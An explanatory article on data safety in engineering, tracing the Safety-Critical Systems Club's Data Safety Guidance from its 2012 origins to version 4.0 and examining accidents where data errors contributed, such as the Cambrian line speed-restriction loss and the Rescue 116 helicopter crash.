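# Data safety and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Data Safety Guidance

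## Safety engineering and the origins of the guidance

Data safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with harm to which data contributes by being wrong, missing, out of date or unsuited to its use. A ship's navigation display can work as designed and still lead the crew onto a rock that the chart shows in the wrong place. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, wrote the main text on the subject, the Data Safety Guidance, and publishes a new edition every year.

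### Basic terms

A hospital infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate the nurse sets. The pump holds a drug library, a file giving the highest rate it will accept for each drug. The pharmacist who builds the library might type 50 millilitres an hour for a strong painkiller when the right limit is 5.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. In this example, the hazard is the pump delivering the painkiller faster than the patient can tolerate, and the harm is that the patient stops breathing. The wrong limit may sit in the file for months without hurting anyone, until a nurse adds a zero by mistake and the pump accepts the figure.

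Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. If the nurses set up 20,000 of these infusions a year, at rates between 1 and 5, and add a stray zero once in every 2,000, they make ten slips a year, each producing a rate between 10 and 50. The same pump running the same software stops all ten if its library has the right limit, and none if the library has the typing error.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The pump's maker can show by testing that the pump never exceeds the limit in its library, but someone also has to show that the limits are right, perhaps with records of a second pharmacist checking every entry. The stated use matters because a library that is fine on an adult ward could be dangerous on a children's ward.

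An integrity level is a grade in a safety standard that sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check a function or component. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four. The software that enforces the pump's limit could well have an integrity level, while the file of limits might have none, though the patient depends on it just as much. The guidance has its own grade for data, the data safety assurance level, which runs from 0 to 4.

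The current edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance*, version 4.0 (2026), defines a data hazard as "Use of data (in the context of a system) that could lead to harm." The definition refers to the use of data because the working group holds that data by itself can neither cause nor prevent harm, so the hazard must lie in what a system does with it. By harm the group mostly means physical harm to people, though it also allows for wider kinds, such as the damage that misinformation does to a society.

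A machine-learning model derives its behaviour from a set of examples called training data. For example, a program that looks for tumours in medical scans can be trained on thousands of scans that doctors have marked up, and mistakes in the marking can carry over into its results.

### The Club and its working group

The Safety-Critical Systems Club brings together engineers, academics, tool suppliers and regulators who work on systems such as railway signalling, air traffic control and medical equipment. It first met in July 1991, with sponsorship from the UK Department of Trade and Industry and the Science and Engineering Research Council. Newcastle University ran it until 2016, when it moved to the University of York. Since December 2020 it has been a community interest company, a British form of company that must use its assets for the benefit of a community. It is not-for-profit and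 has no power to enforce the advice it publishes.

The guidance goes back to a one-day seminar, "How to stop Data causing Harm", that the Club held in London on 4 December 2012. *SCSC seminar* (Dale, 2012) announced it as a look at safety issues "arising from data within systems, or from data used by them". The Institution of Engineering and Technology's page *How to stop data causing harm* lists six talks. Paul Ensor of the UK Hydrographic Office, which makes nautical charts, spoke on the safety of data and information systems. Alan Simpson of the consultancy Ebeni spoke on aeronautical information and how confident anyone could be that it was correct. Others covered industrial standards and national infrastructure projects. All six speakers are also listed as contributors to the 2017 edition, so the guidance owes a good deal to people who had already met the problem in their own industries.

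The working group that came out of the seminar first met on 24 January 2013 at the IT company Logica. It started from the view, still stated on the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Initiative* page, that existing safety practices and standards did not deal with data well enough and that data had already contributed to several incidents. The members hoped to reduce harm and commercial liability and to make businesses more efficient. They agreed to aim for clear guidance on managing data, as distinct from software and hardware, where safety is at stake.

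The group included people from industry, universities and government, as well as independent consultants. It met every six weeks during 2013, according to *Stopping Data causing Harm* (Parsons and Hampton, 2014). The working title of its guidance began "Guidance for management of data where safety is an issue" and also contained "dataware", a word modelled on "software" that the published title does not use. For the next phase, the group planned to write extra material that existing standards could incorporate. Mike Parsons, who co-wrote the paper, chairs the group, which held its 98th meeting in May 2026.

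### How the guidance changed

The group issued the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance (Version 1.0)* on 31 January 2014 as a first draft for outside review. It offered ways of grading and reducing risk, at first only for the types of data the group considered key.

A year later, version 1.2 of the guidance, *Data Safety* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2015), listed twenty-three types of data and covered five in detail. The group chose these five because they seemed most likely to allow progress and were easy to identify in a real system. One was "justification" data, which is whatever people use to argue that a system is safe, so on this view a safety case is itself safety-related data. The group also thought that standards might one day absorb its ideas so fully that a separate document would be unnecessary. Eleven years later, it still hopes standards will adopt its methods,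 but its guidance has grown to three volumes.

The Club has published an edition of the guidance every year since 2014, thirteen in all by February 2026, not counting one internal draft. Since 2015, each has appeared at the Club's annual symposium. Several editions changed little, and a reader with an old copy mostly needs to know whether it came before or after a few larger revisions.

Version 2.0 of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* appeared in January 2017. Feedback on the previous edition had persuaded the group to make the text less theoretical, and the new version set out an explicit management process with objectives to meet. The objectives were few and general because the group considered data safety too young a discipline for a long, detailed list. The new version also added advice on tailoring the work to each system, since what a large safety-critical system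 needs would be excessive for a small one that poses far less risk.

In version 3.0, released in January 2018, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2018) labelled every section of the guidance as normative, informative or discursive. Normative text is prescriptive and is the basis for any claim of compliance. Informative text suggests one way of meeting the normative text but allows others. Discursive text gives background, such as accounts of past accidents. The labelling was meant to help people who wanted to claim compliance, and the group then kept the document stable for several years to give them a fixed target. The objectives changed only slightly in version 3.0. The group also planned to move to a two-year review cycle, but version 3.1 followed after twelve months.

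The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2020) asked readers to regard version 3.2 (February 2020) as an improved 3.0 rather than a new version. Two of its changes lasted. The group replaced the term "data type" with "data category", since programmers already use "data type" for the kind of value a variable holds. It also added the first appendix on machine learning, which took up no more than four pages and was informative, so nobody had to follow it to claim compliance. Machine learning had previously appeared only in the foreword, which from version 3.0 onward listed it as one reason why the use of data was growing.

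In version 3.7, a year before the rewrite, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) added a diagram of the process and an appendix on RADISH, a software tool that automates parts of it. A second new appendix, on AI and autonomy, went well beyond data to cover job losses, the erosion of privacy and existential risk. The older machine-learning appendix now had a section on hallucinations, the false but plausible output that language models sometimes produce. The group also widened its definition of a hazard to cover harm as well as accidents, which presumably includes injuries that build up without any single accident.

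All this had made the document unwieldy. Version 2.0 had twelve appendices and version 3.7 had twenty-three.

### Version 4.0 and its standing

The group released version 4.0 in February 2026 and called it a major rewrite. Volume 1 is normative and covers what an organisation must do. It is short and contains little beyond the properties data may need, six principles, the objectives under each principle, and definitions. Volume 2 is informative and covers how to do it, with a worked example, advice on assigning assurance levels, and two chapters on AI and machine learning. Volume 3 is discursive and explains why, and it includes the summaries of past accidents.

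The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes the process as substantially the same as before. It intends that an organisation conforming to version 4.0 also conforms to earlier versions. Conforming to an earlier version does not guarantee conformance to 4.0, however, because some informative text has become normative. A company with an argument based on version 3.7 therefore needs to check it against the new edition before citing that edition.

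Version 4.0 also groups the normative objectives under the six principles, rather than under the four phases of the management process as in version 3.7. The process has moved to Volume 2, where the group presents it as one possible process. Volume 2 also contains the material on machine learning. The chapters of Volume 1 barely mention training data, which appears as an example in a note on explainability, the property of being open to meaningful explanation to the people who need it. An organisation that builds a machine-learning system and claims conformance must therefore meet the general objectives for its training data, but the more specific advice is optional.

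All of the guidance is voluntary. It supplements existing standards, and where a standard sets specific objectives for data, those objectives take precedence unless the regulator or the person who holds the safety duty agrees otherwise. The guidance can become binding if a formal standard cites it as a requirement or a company writes it into its own procedures. For such cases, Volume 1 uses "shall", "should" and "may" in fixed senses, as standards do. The authors accept no liability for the results of using it, and their views are not necessarily those of their employers.

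Health software in England is subject to two mandatory NHS England standards on clinical risk, DCB0129 and DCB0160, as the Safety-Critical Systems Club noted when it publicised a public consultation on them. A supplier of patient-record software that followed all of the voluntary Data Safety Guidance would still have to meet DCB0129. Its work on data might strengthen its evidence, which is the role the group intends for the guidance.

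### The four phases

The process follows ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk, and has four phases. To establish context, a team describes the system and its intended use, identifies who has a stake in it, and lists the data artefacts. A data artefact is an item or collection of data that the team treats as one unit, such as the infusion pump's drug library. To identify risks, the team looks for ways an artefact could lose a property that safety depends on. For example, the library loses integrity if one of its limits is wrong. To analyse risks, the team judges how likely and how severe the consequences are and sets an assurance level accordingly. To evaluate and treat risks, it decides which ones need action, chooses treatments such as a second pharmacist's check, and then reassesses the risk. The team repeats the process if too much risk remains, and should also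 repeat it whenever the system or its data changes, for instance when the hospital adds a drug to the library.

In version 3.7 of the guidance, the Safety-Critical Systems Club listed its departures from ISO 31000. The standard establishes context for an organisation adopting risk management, and the club extended this to individual projects. The standard counts any uncertainty about an outcome as risk, including the chance of a better result than expected, whereas the guidance counts only adverse effects. The club also merged risk evaluation and treatment, which the standard keeps separate. ISO 31000 recommends reviewing the process and consulting stakeholders throughout, but the club left both to normal project management. That is a lot to leave to a project, since a drug library keeps changing long after the project ends. Version 4.0 makes monitoring a system's behaviour throughout its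 life a normative objective.

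## The argument that data needs its own safety analysis

The four-phase process adds work to any project, including at companies that already look for hazards in their systems. The argument for it is that data shapes what safety-related systems do, so wrong data can lead to harm even when the hardware and software meet their specifications. Data also has features that software assurance, the work of building justified confidence in a program, does not cover: it changes after approval, people reuse it, it ages, systems transform it, and it may have no clear owner. Engineers nevertheless neglect data, so they should analyse it explicitly.

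### Where the argument came from

Most of this argument was in print a decade before the working group first met. Faulkner, Bennett and colleagues (2000) observed that the literature hardly mentioned the subject. They set out the properties safety-related data ought to have and proposed a lifecycle of planned stages for producing and checking it, similar to the one software engineers follow. Between 2001 and 2003, Alastair Faulkner and Neil Storey, his co-author and academic mentor at the University of Warwick, wrote a series of conference papers on how safety-related systems use data and how engineers should manage it. In April 2003, nine years before the seminar that led to the guidance, the Club held a day in London on "Safety in the presence of data", where Storey gave the opening talk and Faulkner the closing one.

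Faulkner (2004) brought this work together in *Data Integrity*, the summary of his engineering doctorate. He proposed that engineers treat data as a component of the system, beside hardware and software, rather than as an aspect of software, which was the usual view. Each component takes a share of the system's safety requirements, so data would need the same rigour as the other two. His literature search at first found only one paper on the subject, by D. Welbourne and N. P. Bester, who had worked on commissioning a large British nuclear plant. They had warned that incorrect data could make correct software fail badly.

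James Inge drew up a taxonomy of data categories and then studied the faults data can have. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), which used his result in version 3.7 of its guidance, he concluded that a rigid taxonomy was unhelpful because the properties of data vary independently of its category. For example, two files may both hold configuration data, but one has to be current to the hour while the other only has to be accurate. The working group therefore asks both what kind of data an artefact is and which properties it must keep.

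By 2020 the subject had grown to cover systems that depend on data for nearly everything they do. Faulkner and Nicholson (2020) applied general system safety management methods to such systems in *Data-Centric Safety*. Faulkner's article for the Club's newsletter, *Data, Data Everywhere* (2020), argued that machine learning and autonomous agents were radically changing how systems use and depend on data. He described data as often "unchallengeable, unverifiable, ubiquitous, unrecorded and invisible". In *data centric safety assurance*, Faulkner and Nicholson explain that their tools rely on interface agreements, which set "soft boundaries" so that engineers can keep the analysis in proportion. These boundaries are a useful addition to the idea of data as a component, since data that flows through several organisations has no obvious edge.

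### What data does in a system

Suppliers often build one generic product and use data to adapt it to each customer. In version 1.2 of the guidance, the Safety-Critical Systems Club described this as a change in how people build systems. Developers had once used data to configure a system and then left it alone, but they were now using it for flexibility.

Faulkner sorted the data in a control system into four kinds. In a railway control centre, configuration data describes the track and equipment. Status data contains what sensors and other systems detect. Operational data contains restrictions that staff enter by hand, such as a closed line after a storm, and the schedule lists the planned train movements. A mistake in any of them can change what the system does. He pointed out that even a timetable can affect safety, because moving two events closer in time may bring two trains closer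 together. Trains travelling at 40 metres per second are 7,200 metres apart at three-minute intervals, but only 2,400 metres apart at one-minute intervals. The signalling should still prevent a collision, but it has less distance in which to do so.

Few engineers would dispute that data matters in systems like these. The argument for analysing it separately is weaker for a simple device with a few settings, which someone can check by eye. Faulkner accepted this and focused on systems with extensive data, where a configuration file may hold hundreds of thousands of items with complex relationships among them.

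### Wrong data in a working system

Faulkner illustrated the danger with an imaginary flight. The crew load a flight plan, which is a list of places to fly over, and the flight management computer steers the aircraft from one to the next. If a position is wrong, the computer may steer accurately towards a mountain, and the aircraft will crash unless the crew or a warning system intervenes. He also cited the 1995 crash of an airliner near Cali, Colombia, whose main cause, in his view, was duplicate identifiers in the navigation data.

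Blaming the computer's specification for a flight into a mountain is fair if the system had some independent way to recognise the bad data, such as a map of the terrain. But a better specification would not catch a wrong value that is as plausible as the right one. The infusion pump in the earlier example can reject a limit of minus 5 millilitres an hour, but it cannot detect that a limit of 50 should have been 5. Designers also cannot always replace doubtful items with cautious defaults. Faulkner warned that a dataset with too many defaults becomes "sterile", because it no longer holds much information about the real world.

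The harm an error can do also depends on how much the system trusts the data. Safe Autonomy's *Road Sign Databases and Safety Critical Data Integrity* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that uses a database of road signs. The database is missing a stop sign, and sun glare makes the real sign hard to see, so the car relies on the database and drives through the junction without stopping. A car that assumed the database was quite likely to be wrong might have coped with the same error. According to the post, once a designer lets a car make safety decisions from the database, someone has to ensure that the data is accurate when first collected and remains accurate through every update and delivery.

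Faulkner also used arithmetic to argue that data needs a stricter target than the system as a whole. If a function needs its hardware, software and data all to work, the failures from each add up. Suppose a signalling function may fail dangerously no more than ten times in 100 million hours. If engineers allot five of those failures to the hardware and five to the software, they leave none for data, and any dangerous data error will take the system over its limit. The arithmetic is sound but hard to apply, because nobody can easily say how often a drug library or a chart will be wrong. The working group avoided the problem by defining its data safety assurance levels as grades of rigour instead of failure rates.

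### How data differs from software

Engineers usually assure hardware and software once, then make infrequent, controlled changes. Data is easier to change, which is one reason developers choose data-driven designs. Version 3.7 of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Data Safety Guidance gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that learns as it drives. Nobody can revise its safety case every time it learns something, so the case may have to allow for such changes in advance. Easy change also creates temptations, such as falsifying records after an accident.

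Faulkner thought the convenience was partly an illusion. Developers may assume that verifying the software validates the system for any data. He argued that, unless a high-integrity system was designed for easy revalidation, showing that it is still safe after a data change often takes much more effort than after a simple software change. The people who load the new data often did not build the system, and he found it unclear whether anyone would retest it before returning it to service.

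Like software, data that suited one system may not suit a similar one when reused. Data can also become wrong over time for its original system. A list of closed runways that was correct on Monday could send an aircraft to a closed runway on Thursday. The same dataset may also need different levels of assurance at different stages, since a mistake that only wastes time in a prototype could injure someone once the system is live.

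Data can become out of date without anyone changing it. If researchers discover that two drugs interact badly, a hospital's prescribing data immediately becomes incomplete. Or a valve inside the system may gradually become slower than its recorded response time. Software can also become unsuited to its environment, but data that describes the world is especially vulnerable to this. Rerunning last year's tests will not reveal the problem if the expected results come from the same old data.

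Systems also filter, combine and summarise data as they pass it along. Suppose four temperature sensors read 19, 20, 21 and 80 degrees. The average is 35, and anyone who sees only the average will not know that one sensor read 80. The working group warns that a combined dataset may be only as trustworthy as its worst source, and that combining data can remove the record of where each item came from.

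Ownership may be the hardest of these features to handle. In version 3.7, the Safety-Critical Systems Club notes that combining data from several sources can create data with no owner in the usual sense. It suggests that the system's owner may then have to take responsibility and send formal requirements back to the suppliers. A single dataset may involve one organisation that needs the data, another that provides it and a third that surveys the site. According to Faulkner, if the last organisation in such a chain corrects mistakes itself, its copy drifts further from the original with every correction, until it is effectively a new dataset and that organisation has taken on the ownership and the liability.

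These are mostly differences of degree. The working group says only that such features are "more readily apparent in data than in software". Many programs now receive frequent updates and contain code from dozens of outside suppliers, so they share some of these problems. The features justify extra checks on data, especially on its age and origin, but they do not show that data is fundamentally different from software.

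### Whether engineers neglect data

The main early evidence that data was neglected comes from Faulkner's own interviews, mostly in the rail industry and some in aviation. He reported that there was no uniform approach to developing or maintaining data, and that many of the engineers had not considered the subject in any detail. Some projects took their data from a single source, which he thought would have caused significant discussion if they had done the same with hardware or software.

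He described the neglect as self-reinforcing. Engineers who treat data as part of the software often leave it out of the hazard analysis and give it no safety requirements of its own. Without requirements, nobody has a reason to structure it well or verify it separately. If an accident follows, investigators may attribute it to the software, and the importance of data stays hidden. This would explain why accident reports seldom name data as a cause. It also makes the claim hard to test, because the reports would look much the same if data errors were rare.

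The interviews have weaknesses as evidence. Faulkner already thought data was not getting enough rigour and wanted to raise its profile. Several people took part only anonymously, and many others declined once they heard the subject, partly because they recognised the problem and did not want to expose it in their own projects. Those who declined may have had worse data than those he interviewed, in which case the interviews understate the neglect.

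Written standards gave Faulkner stronger evidence. The software part of IEC 61508, in the edition he studied, required a design method that could express data structures, but it did not cover how to generate or verify the data in them. In December 2003 Ron Pierce, the secretary of the committee that maintains the standard, wrote to acknowledge that the published papers had contributed to its deliberations. Pierce was also Faulkner's industrial mentor and had written papers with him, so the letter is weak evidence of independent support. The committee had no remit to add a part on data to match the one on software.

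Not every sector neglected data, though. Aviation already had DO-200A, a 1998 standard for processing aeronautical data, which Faulkner found only after a casual remark in an interview. He used its description of a data supply chain in his own work. Practice in 2004 is also a poor guide to practice now, which is likely to vary by sector.

### Three objections

Engineers have reason to analyse data for safety even if, as the working group holds, data by itself does no harm. Much the same is true of software. A program stored on a disk hurts nobody, but engineers still assure programs because of what machines do when they run them. This is a reply to critics who might take the working group's view as an admission that only systems are dangerous and that engineers should analyse those instead. Faulkner similarly thought that data gets its meaning from its intended use.

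A company that sells maps to many customers cannot know all the ways they will use the maps, so it cannot finish the hazard analysis alone. The Safety-Critical Systems Club advises such a producer to make assumptions about its users and state clearly what level of integrity it has worked to. Each user must then check whether that level is high enough for its own use.

Another objection is that a competent hazard analysis already includes data. An engineer who asks how an infusion pump could deliver too much drug should soon think of the drug library. The working group largely accepts this. It sees nothing "intrinsically special" about data-related risks, recommends evaluating them alongside other risks, and expects a separate data safety plan only for matters the ordinary plan does not cover. In version 4.0, the Safety-Critical Systems Club says that most of its advice comes from well-established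 techniques and that the new part is the "explicit and relentless focus on data". This claim is more modest than Faulkner's proposal to make data a separate component.

The disagreement is mainly about whether teams will remember to consider data without a prompt. The group reports one relevant case from 2020, a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through guidewords to find hazards. The team used the group's own guidewords for data and still missed some failures, including what would happen if a system correctly rejected bad data but kept rejecting it for a long time. If a team with data prompts can miss this, a team without them may well miss more. However, the case also shows that prompts don't guarantee that a team will find every failure, and it has no comparison group. A company that already lists its important data in its hazard analyses and considers how each item could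 go wrong probably has little to gain from a separate exercise, beyond a check on its own habits.

The third objection is that software is data. The group lists it as a data category in version 3.7, with the cautious comment that this is helpful "from some perspectives". Its example is Java bytecode, the intermediate form of a Java program, which another program reads as input. Conversely, the file a 3D printer follows to make an aircraft part looks like data but works as a program for the printer. If software and data can't be clearly separated, it seems odd to require a special analysis for data alone.

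The group replies that the philosophical puzzle should not distract from the practical problem that standards often fail to address matters such as reuse, ownership and expiry. It recommends considering software and data together, with an additional view focused on data, because the two need different remedies. The group gives up on a clean definition and relies on the features described above. That seems reasonable, but it leaves engineers to decide case by case which checks a file needs.

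### Testing the boundary

In version 3.7 of its guidance, the Safety-Critical Systems Club suggests two questions that apply whatever people call the file. One is whether the data can make the software behave unsafely, as when an old program with little error checking receives a value outside the expected range. The other is whether the software can damage the data, for example by delaying an urgent message or removing the code that lets a receiver detect errors.

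Suppose a computer on a train needs the train's stopping distance. If the brakes slow the train steadily at 0.7 metres per second squared, a train at speed v needs v² / (2 × 0.7) metres to stop. That is 286 metres at 20 metres per second, 643 at 30 and 1,143 at 40. A programmer can write the formula into the code or store these answers in a look-up table, and the computer will give the same results at those speeds.

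Testing can show that the computer returns a stopping distance of 643 metres for a train at 30 metres per second, but not that 0.7 metres per second squared is the right braking rate for the train. If wet leaves reduce the rate to 0.5, the train needs 900 metres, and the computer's answer is 257 metres too short whether the programmer put 0.7 in the code or in a separate table. In either case, somebody has to check the figure against how the train actually brakes. The risk with a separate table is that it may be left out of the software reviews and not reviewed in any other way.

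Railway interlocking data is harder to classify. An interlocking is the equipment that stops a signaller from setting up conflicting train movements. A supplier can use one general program for many stations and write a data file for each. An entry might allow signal 5 to turn green only if points 12 are set straight ahead and track sections A, B and C are empty. This is a logical rule that could also be written in a program.

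Welbourne and Bester classed data that defines logic operations as "functionality data". Faulkner disagreed, arguing that such elements are better treated as limited variability software, which is written in a restricted language with only a set of ready-made functions. Process industry standards already covered such software. In his view, the rule for signal 5 would be software, while the group's categories would also let an engineer class the file as adaptation data, which configures a system for a particular site.

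The choice affects which mistakes people look for. If the engineer leaves out section C, the signal can turn green while a train is standing there. The engineer may have overlooked it on the plan, or the plan may have been out of date and not shown it. A software reviewer who compares the rule with the plan will catch the first mistake, but catching the second requires comparing the plan with the track, so the rule needs both checks.

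Configuration files that switch functions on and off, which the group calls behavioural data, raise another difficulty. A file with ten on/off settings has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and a supplier may have tested only a few. Suppose one setting on an infusion pump lets nurses override the drug limits. A hospital turns it on in intensive care, where specialists sometimes need to give higher doses, and a technician later copies the same file to the pumps on a general ward. The software works as configured and every limit in the drug library is correct, but the ward's patients have lost the protection of limits that nurses cannot override.

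Part of this is a software problem, because the supplier should know that the pump works properly in every combination it permits. The supplier can reduce the problem by making the pump refuse untested combinations. The hospital still has to decide which permitted combination is right for each ward and make sure each pump has the right file.

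## Accidents in which data errors played a part

Faulkner suspected that investigators blame software for accidents that began with data. Version 3.7 of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance lists 38 accidents in which the working group thinks data played a part. Six of them show how well the argument for data safety fits real events. Official investigators published long reports on two, a failure on a Welsh railway and a helicopter crash in Ireland. The club relies on press reports for an aircraft crash, a hospital scanner and a batch of lost Covid-19 results, so those accounts are less certain. Many engineers would blame the sixth case, the Boeing 737 MAX, on design.

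### Speed limits lost from a railway

Since 2011, drivers on the Cambrian lines in Wales have relied on a screen in the cab instead of lineside signals. A control centre at Machynlleth radios each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, which the screen displays. In October 2017 the system also held seven temporary speed restrictions, all on the coastal branch. They slowed trains near level crossings so that people had time to see a train coming and get clear.

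Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train requested a stretch of track that the system had already given to another train. The computer that sends instructions to trains restarted itself as a precaution, as it did ten to twelve times a year. It kept the temporary restrictions in memory that a restart erases, so they were lost. A second computer, which managed the restrictions, should then have sent a fresh copy but did not.

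Four trains ran along the coast the next morning without the speed restrictions, and the first three drivers reported nothing. At about 10:02 the fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault with the cab display. Nobody was hurt. Someone at a crossing who could see 200 metres along the track would have 24 seconds of warning of a train travelling at 30 km/h, but only nine seconds at 80 km/h.

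The signallers were supposed to catch this kind of failure by comparing the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before letting trains run again after a restart. But the screen showed every restriction in place, each with a green flag. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) explained why in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). The same part of the program on the restrictions computer sent out the restrictions and updated the signallers' screen. When that part stopped, the restrictions never reached the trains, and the screen kept showing their status from before the restart.

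It is less certain why the program stopped. The database held each restriction in two forms, one giving its location in kilometres and the other as a distance from a transponder on the track. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi STS), built a replica and found that the program stopped if the two forms had different identifiers, for example TSR01 in one and TSR07 in the other. RAIB judged that the probable cause, by which it means highly likely, was a corrupted database. It could not be sure, because the staff who restored the service had deleted the database and overwritten the event logs. The club therefore lists availability (data is there when a system needs it) and history (a record of what happened to the data) as the properties that were lost.

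"Data error" only partly describes this incident. A corrupt identifier probably triggered it, but the software was not protected against corrupt records, and nothing monitored whether that part of the program was still running. The software also failed to meet one of its safety requirements, that the screen should always agree with the computer controlling the trains.

Speed control on this railway had to meet integrity level 4, the highest, but Ansaldo had designed the restrictions computer only to level 2. The signallers' check was meant to make up the difference, but it could only work if the screen got its information by a separate route from the one used to send out the restrictions. Neither specification stated this requirement explicitly, and RAIB thought the programmers in Spain probably did not know about it.

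There had been chances to prevent the incident. A French high-speed line used a version of the same product, and its engineers changed the memory so that restrictions would survive a restart. Ansaldo decided that the Cambrian lines did not need the change because signallers were checking the screen. The independent safety assessor had asked for evidence that the French version had been fully assessed, but then accepted a review by the French railway, SNCF, that predated the change.

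Some of the restrictions were still classed as temporary although they dated from 2014 and the industry does not normally keep temporary restrictions for more than six months. Network Rail, which owns the line, had not made them permanent because it planned to close or upgrade the crossings. If it had, they would have been stored in memory that survives a restart. RAIB did not treat the classification as a cause, since the system should have handled temporary restrictions just as safely as permanent ones.

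RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Network Rail to write a mandatory safety procedure for buying software of this kind, to learn more from software failures, and to save the relevant data before restoring a service. It asked Hitachi STS to review its safety processes and to provide a technical fix to ensure that the right restrictions are always present after a restart. Until the fix was in place, staff had to restart the system a second time and check the restrictions independently.

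The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the rail regulator, follows up RAIB's recommendations. ORR (2020) recorded Hitachi's review as implemented, and ORR (2021) did the same for the recommendation on saving failure data. Stewart (2023), writing for the regulator, closed the recommendation on buying software. Stewart (2024) closed the last two, including the technical fix, more than six years after the incident.

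### An island missing from a database

At 00:46 on 14 March 2017, an Irish Coast Guard helicopter with the call sign Rescue 116 hit Black Rock, an island off the west coast of Ireland, and crashed into the sea. All four crew died, and searchers never found two of them. Rescue 116 was flying 200 feet above the sea on its way to refuel at Blacksod, nine nautical miles to the east, before supporting another helicopter that was lifting a casualty from a fishing boat.

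The helicopter had a warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain and obstacles. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the map contained neither the island nor its lighthouse. The system's manufacturer had obtained the map data from outside suppliers. Such a system can work correctly and still give no warning of an island missing from its map. The club classes the omission as a loss of completeness and of fidelity, which is how well data matches what it describes. It also notes that crews are not supposed to navigate by the warning system.

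The crew's other sources of information about Black Rock were inconsistent. AIN (2017), an aviation news service, reported from the preliminary investigation that some maps and charts gave no details of it while others gave full details. The operator's route guide, a set of notes on planned routes, gave the lighthouse's height as 310 feet, which was 110 feet higher than the helicopter was flying. FlightGlobal reported that the crew did not mention the lighthouse or the island in their recorded briefing for the approach, although both were in the guide on board.

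Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU) published its final report, *Sikorsky S-92A, EI-ICR, Black Rock, Co. Mayo, Ireland, 14 March 2017* (2021), more than four years after the accident. It examines Black Rock's absence from the databases and why the crew did not detect the island on radar or by eye. One crew member did see it on an infrared camera shortly before impact, and the commander tried to pull up at the last moment. A summary published with AAIU's *Final Report S92 (EI-ICR) near Black Rock western Ireland, 14 March 2017* (2021) attributes the accident to the crew's lack of awareness of the terrain in very poor visibility and to inadequate safety management at the operator. *Pilots complained of obstacles years before fatal Irish Coast Guard S-92 crash*, in the helicopter magazine Vertical, describes earlier warnings from pilots who flew these routes.

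It is hard to say whether better data would have saved the crew. With it, the warning system might have alerted them in time to climb, even if no one had remembered the island. But a clearer route guide, a fuller briefing or a higher altitude might also have prevented the accident.

The AAIU made 42 safety recommendations. In its preliminary report, a month after the crash, it had asked the operator to review all its route guides and improve the information on obstacle heights, terrain clearance and the limits of the warning database. The Irish aviation regulator accepted all the recommendations addressed to it (IAA, 2021).

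The investigators also found a data error in the helicopter's maintenance monitor, which had recorded the helicopter's position slightly wrongly because of a rounding mistake in the software. The corrected flight path lay 159 feet north and 18 feet west of the recorded one. The mistake was harmless in flight because the monitor did not steer the helicopter. But on an island as small as Black Rock, a shift of 159 feet can matter when working out where the first impact happened.

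### Lost engine data and lost test results

On 9 May 2015 an Airbus A400M, a military transport aircraft with four propeller engines, crashed near Seville a few minutes into a pre-delivery test flight. Four of the six crew died. Three of the engines stuck at high power and did not respond to normal control. The pilots reduced power by moving the thrust levers to idle, but the engines then stuck at idle. The aircraft hit power lines as the crew tried to return to the airport.

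Each engine's control unit uses calibration figures to interpret measurements of torque, the twisting force that drives the propeller. The Safety-Critical Systems Club cites BBC and Reuters reports suggesting that a software installation had wiped these figures, but notes that this was unconfirmed. It treats the crash as a loss of data completeness. If the reports are right, the fault arose during preparation on the ground, and the engines and wiring may have been sound.

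Four engines protect an aircraft well against faults that affect one engine at a time. If each had an independent chance of one in 100,000 of failing on a flight, the chance of losing three or more would be about four in a million billion. A mistake in loading software can defeat this protection, because the same person may repeat it on every engine. The Cambrian signallers' check failed in a similar way, because it depended on the same piece of software as the thing it was checking.

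The club says little about the aircraft's design, although a designer has to decide what an engine should do when its calibration figures are missing. It would be safer for the engine to refuse to start on the ground than to stick at one power setting in the air. The club's entry also gives no recommendations from the accident investigators, so readers can't tell from it how much the data was to blame.

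In October 2020 the British government announced that 15,841 positive Covid-19 test results had been missing from the totals for England between 25 September and 2 October, an average of nearly 2,000 a day. Contact tracers did not reach the people those patients had met, who therefore did not know to isolate. The virus may have spread further as a result, possibly causing deaths, but the club does not estimate how many.

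The results arrived as plain text files, which can be any length. Public Health England loaded them into a spreadsheet template in an old Excel format before passing them to the national database. That format holds at most 65,536 rows, and any rows beyond that were lost without adequate warning. A file of 70,000 rows, for example, would have lost its last 4,464. The newer Excel format holds 1,048,576 rows, so it would only have postponed the problem.

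The row limit of the Excel format was known, so the mistake was using that format for this job without studying its limits. The club lists five data properties that were lost, including completeness, because results were missing, and timeliness, because contact tracing depends on speed. Comparing the number of rows in the file with the number that reached the database would have exposed the loss on the first day. The agency had already decided to replace the system but had not yet done so.

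The word "data" fits this case well because the harm came from records going missing between one system and another. Each test result may have been correct, and the spreadsheet program did not break down. Testing the laboratory equipment or the national database separately would not have revealed the loss.

### A scanner's default setting

Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles gave 206 patients about eight times the intended dose of radiation during brain scans. The overdoses began in February 2008, when the hospital adopted a new protocol and reset the scanner. They continued for 18 months and came to light in August 2009, when a patient reported patchy hair loss. Some patients also had reddened skin.

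In a statement, the hospital blamed a misunderstanding about a default setting in the machine. By this account, the scanner delivered the dose its settings called for, much as the infusion pump in the earlier examples applies a wrong limit. The club identifies the lost property as verifiability, the ability to check whether data is right. No one at the hospital seems to have compared the dose the new protocol should give with the dose patients were getting.

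The Safety-Critical Systems Club bases its account on an October 2009 *Los Angeles Times* article and reports no official findings or recommendations. The hospital's explanation is plausible, but the hospital was one of the parties responsible. The scanner's manufacturer might have asked why a default could lead to eight times the intended dose without an obvious warning.
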